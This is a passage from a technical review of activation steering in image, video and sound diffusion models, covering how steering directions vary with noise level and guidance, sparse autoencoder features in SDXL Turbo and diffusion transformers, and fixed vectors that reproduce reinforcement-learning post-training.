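The shared field matched the per-step fields, which Konovalova and colleagues describe as temporal invariance. But they also edit a separate summary of the prompt, and the last row shows that this edit alone gives a score of 26.5. Steering the word stream in the last two steps therefore had no measurable effect. This may explain the match without temporal invariance, since a shared vector could hardly do worse than a per-step one in those steps.

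The direction changes across denoising steps. For every concept, its cosine similarity with the first-step direction was lowest at the third or fourth step. Even at the second step, the similarity was only 0.26 in the worst combination of concept and block, though unrelated directions would score close to 0. Konovalova and colleagues note that the direction changes most when the word stream it belongs to has little influence on the output. They cite an analysis by Mazur and colleagues in which the stream's share of that influence fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the fourth.

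One vector is therefore enough on this model largely because only two steps matter. Reusing a first-step field also worked on the 28-step version of Flux.1, where it reduced nudity detections on I2P from 605 to 152. There is no comparison with per-step fields for that model, but recording only the first step takes 0.57 seconds per prompt, compared with 13.33 seconds for all 28.

### Directions at different noise levels

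The first denoising step is a good source of vectors in Flux.1 because the words of the prompt enter the network without noise, even when the image is still pure noise. A direction learned from images lacks this advantage. Wang and colleagues, who found that the U-Net blocks next to the bottleneck worked best, had to learn each direction from labelled photographs because their models accept no prompt.

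To find suitable noise levels, they trained linear classifiers, or probes, on activations from two sources. For the forward probe, they added noise to labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, ran the network on them once, and tried to predict the label from the activations. For the reverse probe, they recorded the model's activations as it generated pictures, then labelled each recording with the class that another classifier assigned to the finished picture.

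At low noise, the forward probe was more than 80% accurate. At high noise it was close to chance, but the reverse probe could still predict what the picture would become. This sampler adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the final picture, and early activations can contain signs of it. In the forward process, heavy noise is added to a photograph and hides it. Activations from generation would therefore be the better source at high noise, but collecting them requires generating many pictures of the target, which is slow if the model rarely draws it.

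Wang and colleagues then compared directions from different noise levels. Directions from low noise levels were similar to those from intermediate levels, but much less similar to those from high levels. Steering followed the same pattern, working well with directions learned at a noise-to-signal ratio $\sigma$ between 0.6 and 2, and worse with those learned at $\sigma=5$.

A simplified model shows how a direction can turn as noise increases. Suppose two classes have normal distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and their means differ by $\delta$. The direction that best separates noisy examples is then

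$$v(\sigma)\propto(\Sigma+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\delta.$$

Along a principal component with variance $\nu_i$, this multiplies the mean difference by $1/(\nu_i+\sigma^2)$. For two components with variances 1 and 0.01 and equal mean differences, the weights at $\sigma=0.1$ are 0.99 and 50, so the direction lies almost entirely along the lower-variance component. At $\sigma=2$ the weights are 0.20 and 0.25, and the direction has turned by about 38 degrees. Between $\sigma=2$ and $\sigma=5$ it turns by only another 5 degrees.

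The model therefore explains some drift, but not the poor steering at $\sigma=5$. Estimation error is a more likely cause, because when noise hides the difference between the classes, a direction learned from a limited number of examples mostly reflects chance.

The formula also suggests that a plain mean difference is the best direction if all components vary equally, or if the noise is so strong that differences in their variance no longer matter. Neither condition is likely to hold at the low noise levels where photographs are informative. Wang and colleagues instead use a recursive feature machine, which fits a classifier for the target class, finds the directions in activation space that most affect the classifier's output, stretches the space along them, and fits again.

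In an appendix, they compare the two kinds of direction on the kuvasz, a large white dog. The learned direction produced a recognisable kuvasz in 30.5% of pictures, and the mean difference did so in 6.2%. Most of the mean-difference pictures showed a similar dog standing in profile. That may be because the vector has separate entries for every position in the feature map, so it includes the average outline of the training dogs. CASteer avoids this by averaging over positions. The comparison covers only one class, the hardest of the four they tried on ImageNet, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gap elsewhere.

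### Different treatment for high and low noise

The method that Wang and colleagues built on these findings has two parts. At intermediate and low noise, it adds one learned direction $v$ to the activations $H$ of a single block:

$$H\leftarrow H+w\,\|H\|\,v.$$

The factor $\|H\|$ scales the edit in proportion to the size of the activations, which changes from step to step. The sampler then amplifies the difference between the clean images predicted with and without the edit.

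At high noise, where the photographs gave no usable direction, the method corrects the predicted image itself. It estimates the clean image from simple statistics: a mean $\mu_c$ and principal components $u_{cj}$ with variances $\nu_{cj}$. For a noisy image $x$, rescaled so that its signal has full strength, the estimate for class $c$ is

$$D_c(x;\sigma)=\mu_c+\sum_j\frac{\nu_{cj}}{\nu_{cj}+\sigma^2}\,\langle u_{cj},x-\mu_c\rangle\,u_{cj}.$$

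The correction is $D_c-D_{\mathrm{all}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{all}}$ uses the statistics of the whole dataset. When $\sigma$ is very large, the fractions approach zero and the correction approaches $\mu_c-\mu_{\mathrm{all}}$, a mean-difference vector computed on pixels.

The main competitor was TFG, a form of gradient guidance. At each step, it uses an ordinary image classifier to calculate which change to the noisy image would make the target class more likely. On CIFAR-10, TFG took about 16 times as long as the two-part method.

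| Method on CIFAR-10 | Target accuracy | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance (TFG) | 77.1% | 73.9 |
| Guidance by a classifier trained on noisy images | 86.0% | 41.9 |
| Pixel correction only, at its stronger setting | 80% | 120 |
| Activation steering only | 94.8% | 40.3 |
| Both parts | 96.6% | 41.4 |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from the single activation direction. The high-noise correction added 1.8 percentage points.

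In runs without the pixel correction, Wang and colleagues also varied which of the 100 steps they steered. Steering the second half reached 90.2%, while steering the first half reached only 24.2%. Steering only near the noise level where they had learned the direction reached 13.4%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. A useful edit therefore had to build up over many steps, and the fixed direction worked well enough even though most of those steps were at other noise levels.

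In Flux.1, an edit has to come in the first half of the process, because the text stream loses its influence as the image forms. Wang and colleagues' image directions, by contrast, match the activations only once much of the noise is gone. A steering schedule that suits one kind of vector may therefore not suit another.

The method also beat gradient guidance on harder tasks, although its accuracy was uneven. It averaged 75.8% against 59.8% on four ImageNet classes, and 14.1% against 2.2% on four bird species, at least three of which were absent from the model's training classes. It produced blond men, who make up only 1% of the celebrity photographs used for training, in 68.4% of attempts, compared with 46.7% for TFG. The method needs labelled examples of each target (1,000 per class on CIFAR-10), whereas TFG needs a ready-made classifier. On ImageNet, the researchers also chose the strength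 and the range of steps separately for each class.

A fixed direction seems to work less well for artistic style. *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) trains a small module that changes the activations according to the prompt, mainly in late steps, when texture forms. A single direction extracted from those changes shifted style about 69% as much as the module did at the same level of content preservation. The fixed direction ignores both the prompt and the noise level, so the smaller shift may not be due to the noise level. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* also uses a small network to compute a new offset at each step.

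### The effect of classifier-free guidance

Many text-to-image models run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference between the two noise predictions, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_u$:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_u+w(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)=w\,\epsilon_c-(w-1)\,\epsilon_u.$$

If steering changes the prompted prediction by $D_c$ and the unprompted one by $D_u$, the guided prediction changes by

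$$\Delta\tilde\epsilon=w\,D_c-(w-1)\,D_u.$$

The same edit can therefore have very different effects depending on where the experimenter applies it. These are the possibilities at a common guidance scale of 7.5.

| Change with the prompt | Change without the prompt | Change in the guided prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | $D$ | $D$ |
| $D$ | 0 | $7.5D$ |
| $D$ | $-D$ | $14D$ |
| 0 | $D$ | $-6.5D$ |

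Steering both passes equally cancels the amplification, and steering only the unprompted pass reverses the edit. In practice, adding the same vector to both passes seldom changes both predictions equally, because the activations differ, and guidance magnifies the difference. If the prompted prediction moves by $1.1D$ and the unprompted one by $D$, the guided prediction moves by $8.25D-6.5D=1.75D$, so a 10% difference between the passes increases the total effect by 75%.

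This may help explain why a constant strength did so badly in CASteer. If the edit ran in both passes, guidance would have amplified little of a constant vector's effect. A projection-based edit removes more where the concept is stronger, usually in the prompted pass, and guidance would then amplify most of that removal.

One way to avoid the problem is to give steering its own pass. In an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wang and colleagues ran the network a third time, with the prompt and the steering direction together, to get a prediction $\epsilon_s$. They combined the three as

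$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_u+7.5(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)+4(\epsilon_s-\epsilon_c).$$

The edit's multiplier is now 4 at any guidance scale. The direction, learned from photographs with blurred and sharp backgrounds, reduced background sharpness by 27.6%. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes another solution, which uses a separate vector for each pass and each group of steps. Two groups of steps capture most of what eight do.

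### Diffusion models that write text

Unlike ordinary language models, image generators work with images and denoise repeatedly, so it is hard to tell which difference makes steering vectors drift. Masked diffusion language models help separate the two because they work with text but generate it over several steps, starting with every word masked and filling the words in. The comparison is imperfect because each position in these models can also use later words, whereas ordinary language models use only earlier ones.

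*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) examines whether simple directions can control such models at all, since a vector's effect may depend strongly on both the denoising step and the token's position. *ILRR* (2026) uses a reference text that has the desired property instead of a fixed vector. At each chosen step, it masks the reference to the same degree as the current draft and runs both through the network. At selected layers, it then moves the draft's activations towards those of the reference. Matching the amount of masking matters because the difference between a complete text and a draft that is 80% masked would mostly reflect the missing words. Wang and colleagues faced a similar mismatch between clean and noisy photographs, so the problem probably comes at least partly from denoising and not only from images. However, ILRR needs an extra run of the network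 at every steered step, and its edit depends on one particular reference text.

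## Switching single learned features on and off in image models

Most of the directions described so far came from examples of a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions at once, without labels. In text models, SAE features scored below mean-difference vectors on AxBench. The gap is smaller in image models, where the experimenter can also choose which part of the picture to change.

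### Four dictionaries for SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net contains 11 transformer blocks that bring in information from the prompt. Each adds an update $\Delta$ to a residual stream $D$:

$$D^{\mathrm{out}}_{ij}=D^{\mathrm{in}}_{ij}+\Delta_{ij},$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the position on a 16 × 16 grid laid over the picture.

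The SAEs learn from the update that each block adds to the stream, not from the stream itself. The stream contains everything that earlier layers have written to it, so features learned from it would not show which block contributed what. Steering is no harder this way, because a vector added to the update also ends up in the stream.

Surkov and colleagues chose the four blocks whose removal changed pictures most visibly, and later measured the change as a perceptual distance.

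| Block | Location | Change when removed | Variance explained with 20 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition (down.2.1) | Encoder | 0.512 | 78.8% |
| Middle (mid.0) | Bottleneck | 0.345 | 66.5% |
| Detail (up.0.0) | Decoder | 0.395 | 70.6% |
| Style (up.0.1) | Decoder | 0.521 | 74.2% |

The other seven transformer blocks scored between 0.161 and 0.281. But some of the U-Net's convolutional blocks scored up to 0.851, so the SAEs miss parts of the network that have a large effect on the picture.

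Each update is a list of 1,280 numbers per position. The main SAEs approximate it as a sum of at most 160 features from a dictionary of 5,120. Surkov and colleagues trained each SAE on 384 million updates, recorded while the model generated images for 1.5 million prompts in a single step each. The last column of the table gives the explained variance, the share of the variation in the updates that an SAE reproduces, for smaller versions with 20 active features. Explained variance was between 51% and 68% with five active features and rose with every increase in that number, so the main SAEs reproduce more of the variation than the table shows.

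The features also have clearer meanings than individual neurons. Pictures that strongly activated the same composition-block feature had an average CLIP similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for neurons and 0.57 for random pictures. The gap between features and neurons was smallest in the middle block, where features scored 0.70 and neurons 0.67.

### Painting a feature onto part of a picture

To switch on a feature with direction $f$, the experimenter draws a region with a brush and adds the feature there:

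$$\Delta'_{ij}=\Delta_{ij}+\alpha M_{ij}f.$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. Surkov and colleagues added a tiger-texture feature over a pirate's face and over a cat except for its ears, and subtracted a beard feature from the pirate's chin. This is activation addition limited to part of the grid. It differs from clamping because the amount added does not depend on the feature's current value.

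A diffusion model works on the whole picture from the first step, and each grid position corresponds to the same part of the picture throughout, so an experimenter can choose where in the picture to switch a feature on or off. Text steering has no real counterpart. An experimenter can restrict a vector to certain tokens, but nobody knows which token positions will hold a character's description before the model has written it.

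How far a change spreads beyond the targeted region depends on the block. In one test, Surkov and colleagues strengthened features where they were already active. Style-block features changed pixels in those regions about three times as much as pixels elsewhere, while composition-block features changed them only about 1.3 times as much. Painting a composition feature onto a small region is therefore likely to alter the rest of the picture too.

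### From one step to many, and from Turbo to SDXL

The SAEs, trained only on one-step generation, also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step process and in the separate SDXL base model. The base-model result is vector transfer, since the same directions steer a second model. A feature that made pictures look "evil" had a similar effect in one-step Turbo, four-step Turbo and 25-step SDXL. The base model uses classifier-free guidance, so the researchers added each feature in the prompted pass and subtracted it in the unprompted one.

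Explained variance stayed high throughout denoising in both models. Surkov and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare the features active at neighbouring steps, and found that the set of active features changed little after the first few steps.

These measurements are encouraging but indirect. Small changes between neighbouring steps can add up, so the overlap does not establish that the first and last steps use the same features. High explained variance shows that the dictionary as a whole still fits, but not that each feature keeps its effect. The evidence for that is example pictures. The two models are also closely related, because SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL, trained to produce in a few steps what SDXL produces in many. For a similar reason, Surkov and colleagues expect their features to work in most of the roughly 8,700 published adaptations of SDXL. Success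 there would be weak evidence that the features transfer to models trained independently.

Adding a feature from the first denoising step changed the picture a great deal, while starting later kept more of the original. Style-block features took effect later in denoising than composition-block features.

### Features, neurons and plain steering on RIEBench

To compare features with other ways of steering, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark of 296 edits in nine categories. Each edit starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bird on a rock and a leopard on a rock. The model draws both from the same starting noise, and a segmentation model marks the bird in one picture and the leopard in the other. To give the bird some of the leopard's appearance, the test ranks the features of all four blocks by the score

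$$\gamma_\rho=\frac{s^{\mathrm{leopard}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'}s^{\mathrm{leopard}}_{\rho'}}-\frac{s^{\mathrm{bird}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'}s^{\mathrm{bird}}_{\rho'}},$$

where $s_\rho$ is the average activation of feature $\rho$ inside the marked region and the sums cover all features of the same block. A feature that makes up 4% of the activation in the leopard and 1% in the bird scores 0.03. The model then draws the bird prompt again while the test adds the highest-scoring features and subtracts the lowest-scoring ones. Every position in the region gets the same update, although the update differs between denoising steps.

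A good edit increases the picture's CLIP similarity to the leopard prompt while keeping the perceptual distance from the original bird picture small. Surkov and colleagues tried three editing methods. The first used 40 to 640 SAE features, and the second used 12,800 to 204,800 neurons. The third, plain steering, added the average update inside the leopard and subtracted the average update inside the bird, which amounts to a mean-difference vector from a single pair of pictures.

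| Edit | Examples | Outcome at equal distance from the original | Block supplying most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | Neurons best for large changes | Detail |
| Add object | 27 | No significant difference | Detail |
| Delete object | 43 | No significant difference | Detail |
| Change content | 21 | SAE features and plain steering beat neurons | Detail |
| Change pose | 20 | No method worked well | Detail |
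| Change colour | 30 | SAE features and plain steering beat neurons | Style |
| Change material | 26 | SAE features and plain steering beat neurons | Style |
| Change background | 46 | No significant difference | Style |
| Change style | 47 | SAE features and plain steering beat neurons | Style |

Steering with SAE features worked about as well as plain steering in nearly every category. This partly follows from the method, because the more features an SAE edit moves, the closer it gets to the plain steering edit, apart from what the SAE fails to reproduce. The SAE's advantage is that a researcher can inspect a few dozen features and leave some out, which is impossible with a single dense vector.

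Surkov and colleagues also stress that SAE edits need far fewer components than neuron edits, which used 320 times as many in their settings. But their smallest neuron edit changed 6% of all the neurons in the four blocks, while their smallest SAE edit changed 0.2% of the features. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well editing a few hundred neurons would have worked.

Pose edits probably failed because adding the same vector everywhere in a region cannot specify where each body part should move. Deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

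Few of the selected features came from the composition block, even though its features had strong effects when painted by hand. This is probably because the two pictures in each pair share their starting noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions are already similar and the block's features differ too little to rank highly. The benchmark may therefore underrate this block.

The middle block also supplied few features, and painting with them had only subtle effects. This is relevant to whether small feature maps or dilution by the skip connections weakened Wang and colleagues' bottleneck edits. In SDXL Turbo, all four blocks have 16 × 16 maps, so map size cannot explain why the middle block has weaker effects than its neighbours. Dilution could explain it, but so could a difference in what the blocks do, since Surkov and colleagues found that middle-block features often represent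 abstract properties, such as a position within the picture.

### Single features in diffusion transformers

Surkov and colleagues repeated the experiment on the fast version of Flux.1, with an SAE of 12,288 features at layer 18. Adding a feature at that layer alone required strengths of up to 50. Adding the same feature at all 39 layers from 18 onwards worked at strengths near 1 and gave better results in seven of the nine categories. Neither method succeeded at deleting objects or changing poses.

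The total amount added is similar in both cases, since 39 additions at strength 1 sum to 39 if the layers in between don't change them. The benefit therefore seems to come from spreading the addition out. Surkov and colleagues suspect the normalisation layers are responsible. These layers rescale each vector before a block uses it, so one very large addition makes everything else in the stream relatively small. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) also identifies normalisation as a particular difficulty in steering Flux.1 with SAE features.

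A more demanding test uses only one feature per edit. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Their method finds a feature from a written description such as "red dress". For each feature, they take the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture, and average their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a pair of image and text networks similar to CLIP. They then pick the feature whose average is closest to the embedding of the description. Matching "red dress" directly can return a feature for dresses instead of redness, so a contrastive version first subtracts the embedding of "dress".

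The benchmark has 1,000 cases, with 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. Xu and colleagues added the chosen direction inside the object's outline at every denoising step and measured how much better that region matched the description. For comparison, they regenerated the image from a rewritten prompt. They also used the activations from that run to compute a dense difference vector for each case, so the dense vector draws on information that the single-feature method does not have.

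| Gain in match to the description (× 1,000) | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| Dense difference vector | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| One feature, contrastive match | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| One feature, direct match | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |

The single-feature results are averages over 15 SAEs. With contrastive matching, one feature achieved 69% to 82% of the dense vector's gain, and the best SAE achieved 86% on SANA-Sprint. The rewritten prompt matched the description well but changed the surroundings much more. On SANA-Sprint, the perceptual distance outside the object was 0.393 for the rewritten prompt, 0.147 for the dense vector, and 0.153 to 0.176 for contrastive features.

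These gains are somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues tried several strengths and counted only the highest gain in each case. Even an irrelevant vector can slightly improve the match at some strength, and the main comparison includes no random direction as a control. Still, the choice of feature clearly mattered, since the contrastive match beat the direct match for every SAE in every model.

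The last column also shows measured results for vector transfer. Xu and colleagues trained their SAEs on SANA-Sprint and used them to steer SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint derives. One feature captured about as much of the dense vector's gain on SANA as on SANA-Sprint. This adds numerical support to the finding from SDXL, but the two models are again closely related.

### The share of steerable features in a vision encoder

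In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how many of a dictionary's features are useful for steering, which successful examples alone don't show. They studied CLIP's image encoder, which doesn't generate images but can classify them by comparing each one with a list of words. They set one feature at a time to a very high value at every image patch and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. A feature's steerability is the sum of the squared changes, so moving all the probability to one word scores about 1, and spreading it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1.

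Of 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1. In the deeper layers, the share was typically 10% to 15%. About 100 of the layer 11 features moved nearly all the probability to a single word. The features that scored lower may still be useful. Some may work only in combination with others, the word list may lack a term for what they represent, or the extreme setting may have pushed activations too far outside their usual range.

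Individual neurons were steerable about as often as features, but a quarter of the features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons (192) reached about 50. The features reached more words because the dictionary has 49,152 of them, while the residual stream has only 768 neurons. On average, each neuron tested reached more words than each feature did.

Writing the word "tiger" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues reduced such errors in this encoder by setting 495 features associated with written words to zero. Accuracy on three sets of such images rose from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.54 to 0.79, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points.

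### Instability, cost and the choice of concept

In CASteer, Gaintseva and colleagues argue that mean-difference vectors are preferable to SAEs in diffusion models because SAEs are unstable, need extensive training, and don't let researchers choose in advance which concepts to learn.

The evidence for instability comes mainly from language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one large SAE for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features, as the SDXL Turbo ones do, varied more than an older type. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), however, reports that the stable features account for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance, while each unstable one has little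 effect. The unstable features lie in the same low-dimensional regions of activation space in every run, but each run divides these regions differently.

Instability matters less for steering than for interpretation. Someone who wants to paint tiger stripes needs only one dictionary with a working stripe feature, even if another run would have split stripes into two features. But instability does weaken any claim that the dictionary lists the concepts the model uses.

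A mean-difference vector is the better choice for controlling a single known concept. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute for one concept, whereas CASteer needs only a set of prompt pairs, and plain steering matched SAE features on most of RIEBench. An SAE makes more sense for many different edits, since one training run supplies thousands of directions. Training the SAE on a fast one-step model and reusing it in the slower original also reduces the compute needed.

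Text search, as in *D-Scope*, partly answers the objection about choice, but it can find only features the dictionary contains. One of Xu and colleagues' SAEs explained 99.97% of the variance while using 1.5% of its features, which left few to search. Subtracting the average activation before training usually made the SAE use more features. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead combines an SAE with a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units correspond to named concepts. In its example pictures, steering these units produced cleaner images than steering ordinary SAE features. However, choosing the concepts in advance partly gives up the original appeal of SAEs, which was that they could find directions nobody had thought to look for.

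## Constant vectors in diffusion transformers for images, video and sound

Diffusion transformers don't have the changing width or skip connections of a U-Net, and their blocks work much like those of a language model. Some of the best results for constant vectors outside text come from these models, although the usual method of computing a vector by averaging can miss most of the effect.

### What a diffusion transformer shares with a language model

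A diffusion transformer divides a compressed image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, so patches take the place of words. Video models use patches from many frames, and music models use short stretches of time. Each transformer block adds its output to a residual stream of constant width, so activation addition can use the same formula as in language models.

Some of the models, such as SANA, take in the prompt through cross-attention. Others, including Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), use joint attention, in which every token can attend to both image and text tokens.

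As with a U-Net, denoising usually takes many steps, but many diffusion transformers predict a velocity instead of the noise. If $t$ runs from 0 for a clean image $x_0$ to 1 for pure noise $\epsilon$, the noisy image is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$. The velocity is $\epsilon-x_0$, the direction in which the image moves as $t$ rises. The sampler moves in the opposite direction, from $t=1$ to $t=0$.

### Reproducing reinforcement learning with fixed vectors

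Developers often improve a trained image generator with reinforcement learning (RL). A scoring program rates the generator's pictures, and training changes the weights to raise the ratings. The improvement depends on the prompt, since a shop sign has to show the words the user asked for. It seems natural for the change inside the network to depend on the prompt too.

Meral, Oktay and colleagues tested this in November 2026, in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They froze the original model and added a fixed vector to every token at the output of each block:

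$$\tilde h_{\ell,i}=h_{\ell,i}+s_{\ell,p,k}\quad\text{for every token } i.$$

Here $\ell$ is the block, $p$ is the guidance pass and $k$ is the first or second half of the denoising steps. The image and text streams have separate vectors, which are the same for every prompt, token and random seed. SD3.5-M has 47 block outputs of 1,536 numbers each, so the vectors for all four combinations of pass and half contain 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA previously trained with RL for the same model.

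To find the vectors, the researchers took pictures made by the RL-tuned model, added noise to them, and trained the vectors until the steered original predicted nearly the same velocity $v$ as the tuned model:

$$\mathcal L(s)=\mathbb E\,\big\|v_{\mathrm{base}+s}(x_t,t,y)-v_{\mathrm{RL}}(x_t,t,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $y$ is the prompt. The training never used the reward. They also computed mean-difference vectors for comparison, by averaging the difference between the two models' activations over tokens, prompts and noise levels.

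| Original model | Reward used in RL | Share of gain, mean difference | Share of gain, fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore, without a penalty for drifting from the original | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Legible text (OCR) | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects and attributes (GenEval) | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| Flux.1 | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
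| Flux.1 | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference (HPSv3) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Solving visual puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The fitted vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain on the six image models. On one video model they exceeded the gain. This can happen because the fit matches velocities, not rewards, so the remaining mismatch can raise or lower the score. The video evidence is more limited. Meral and colleagues examined six public RL-tuned video models and found only two that clearly improved on the reward they measured. The 95% interval for the puzzle model runs from 76.2% to 105.6%.

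The vectors also fixed largely the same failures as RL did. On GenEval, the original model failed and the tuned model succeeded on 641 combinations of prompt and seed. The steered model solved 91.4% of these, while the tuned model solved 93.3% when given the next seed.

The fitted vectors raised the PickScore by 1.4 points, whereas random vectors of the same length lowered it by 4.7. Adding words about quality to the prompt raised it by only 0.06. Because the vectors don't depend on the number of tokens, those fitted on 512-pixel images also worked at 1,024 pixels, and those fitted on 33-frame clips also worked on 81-frame clips, with little loss.

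Steering also reproduced the side effects of RL for PickScore. Colour variation fell to 55% of the original with RL and 54% with steering, and variety among pictures generated from the same prompt fell to 52% with both.

In another experiment, Meral and colleagues left out the tuned model and ran RL on the frozen SD3.5-M, training only the vectors. These vectors achieved 103.6% of ordinary RL's gain on PickScore and 104.6% of its gain on text. In a study with 25 raters, people preferred the steered pictures to the original model's in 60% to 65% of comparisons, and had no clear preference between the steered pictures and the RL-tuned model's. Sinii and colleagues had already found a similar result in language models, where steering vectors trained on a mathematics reward matched or nearly matched full RL fine-tuning.

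These vectors do much better than those on AxBench, but their task is easier in that the original model can already draw letters and follow prompts, if unreliably, and RL rewards the same general improvement on every prompt. Steering did worse when the model had to learn something new. Meral and colleagues fine-tuned Flux.1 on pictures of six fictional people, then fitted vectors to the result. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial likeness, compared with 81% to 91% for a LoRA of the same size. They reproduced each person's general look but not their identity. After RL, by contrast, a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage over the vectors on any of the image models tested.

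### Why averaging misses the change

Mean-difference vectors recovered less of the gain than fitted vectors on every model, but for different reasons. For PickScore on SD3.5-M, their direction was nearly right but they were too short. Rescaling them to the fitted vectors' length raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors.

For legible text, rescaling achieved only 62% of the fitted vectors' gain, compared with 87% for PickScore. Meral and colleagues split each fitted vector into a part along the mean difference and a part perpendicular to it. Adding only the part along the mean difference kept 24% of the gain, while adding only the perpendicular part kept 96%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the network's response isn't linear. This useful perpendicular part can be small. In a shorter run that started from the mean difference, the final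 vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it, so the perpendicular part was only about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

A linear approximation shows how averaging can miss such a part. Suppose RL changes an activation by $\delta$, and a matrix $J$ describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in that activation. Both vary with the prompt, the token and the noise level. The mean is the constant closest to the changes in the activations, while the fit looks for the constant that best reproduces the changes in the output:

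$$s_{\mathrm{mean}}=\mathbb E[\delta],\qquad s_{\mathrm{fit}}=\big(\mathbb E[J^\top J]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb E[J^\top J\,\delta].$$

If $J$ were the same everywhere and invertible, the mean and the fitted value would be equal. Otherwise, the fit gives more weight to places where the output is more sensitive. For example, if RL changes an activation by −1 at 90 background tokens, where the output barely responds ($J=0.1$), and by +4 at ten tokens where letters belong ($J=1$), the mean is −0.5 but the fitted value is about +3.6. The mean has the wrong sign because most of the tokens are background.

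The measurements are consistent with this. The average change that the RL-trained LoRA made to the activations, added as a constant, closed 62.5% of the gap in velocity for PickScore but only 30.8% for text rendering, so the text-rendering change varies more from input to input. The largest components of the text-rendering vectors also contributed little to the gain. Meral and colleagues removed everything along the eight directions in which the original model's activations vary most, and the vectors still produced the whole gain. The components along those eight directions produced only 8% of the gain on their own, although they accounted for 64% of the vectors' squared length in the text stream.

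The fitted vectors are not unique, so their success doesn't identify a single direction for legible text. A run that started from zero improved text nearly as much as the one that started from the mean difference, but the two sets of vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33.

Averaging may also be a poor choice for other tasks, as it was when Wang and colleagues tried to generate a particular breed of dog.

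### How one vector has different effects on different prompts

The vectors contain no information about the words on a sign, so the frozen network must combine the vectors with the prompt. Meral and colleagues traced where this happens in SD3.5-M.

Adding only the fitted vectors for the first half of the steps kept 95% of the gain on text, while adding only those for the second half kept 14%. Using only the vectors for the prompted pass worked better than using the full set, while using only those for the unprompted pass made the pictures worse. The last two results follow from classifier-free guidance, which subtracts the unprompted prediction, so similar vectors in the two passes partly cancel.

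Within the full set, the text-stream vectors had more effect than the image-stream vectors. Used alone, the text-stream vectors raised PickScore by 1.31 points, compared with 0.02 for the image-stream vectors. Steering through the image stream can still work, since new vectors fitted to that stream alone recovered 85% of the RL gain on PickScore and 91% on text.

The final picture comes from the image stream, so a change to the text stream can affect it only through joint attention. An attention layer compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to compute weights, then uses those weights to average the tokens' values. The researchers ran the steered model but replaced the text keys and values used by the image tokens with those from the unsteered model. This left only 20.5% of the gain on text and 10.5% of the gain on PickScore. The same replacement in the RL-tuned models left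 26.4% and 24.5%, so both RL and the vectors produce most of their gains through these keys and values.

They then tested the route in reverse. The text-tuned model kept 95.2% of its gain when its image tokens used keys and values from the original model with the text-rendering vectors added, and 44.0% when the PickScore vectors were added instead.

The mathematics of attention shows how a constant can have an effect that depends on the prompt. Let $m$ be the share of an image token's attention that goes to the text, and suppose every text key moves by the same vector $\delta$. If $q$ is the token's query and $d$ is the length of the query, the new share $m'$ satisfies

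$$\frac{m'}{1-m'}=\frac{m}{1-m}\;e^{\,q^\top\delta/\sqrt d}.$$

Suppose two patches each give 20% of their attention to the text. If the exponent is 1.1 for the first, where a letter belongs, that patch's share rises to 43%, while an exponent of 0 for the second, a patch of sky, leaves its share at 20%. The first patch then draws more on the prompt, whatever the prompt is. In the real network, normalisation also makes the shift differ between tokens.

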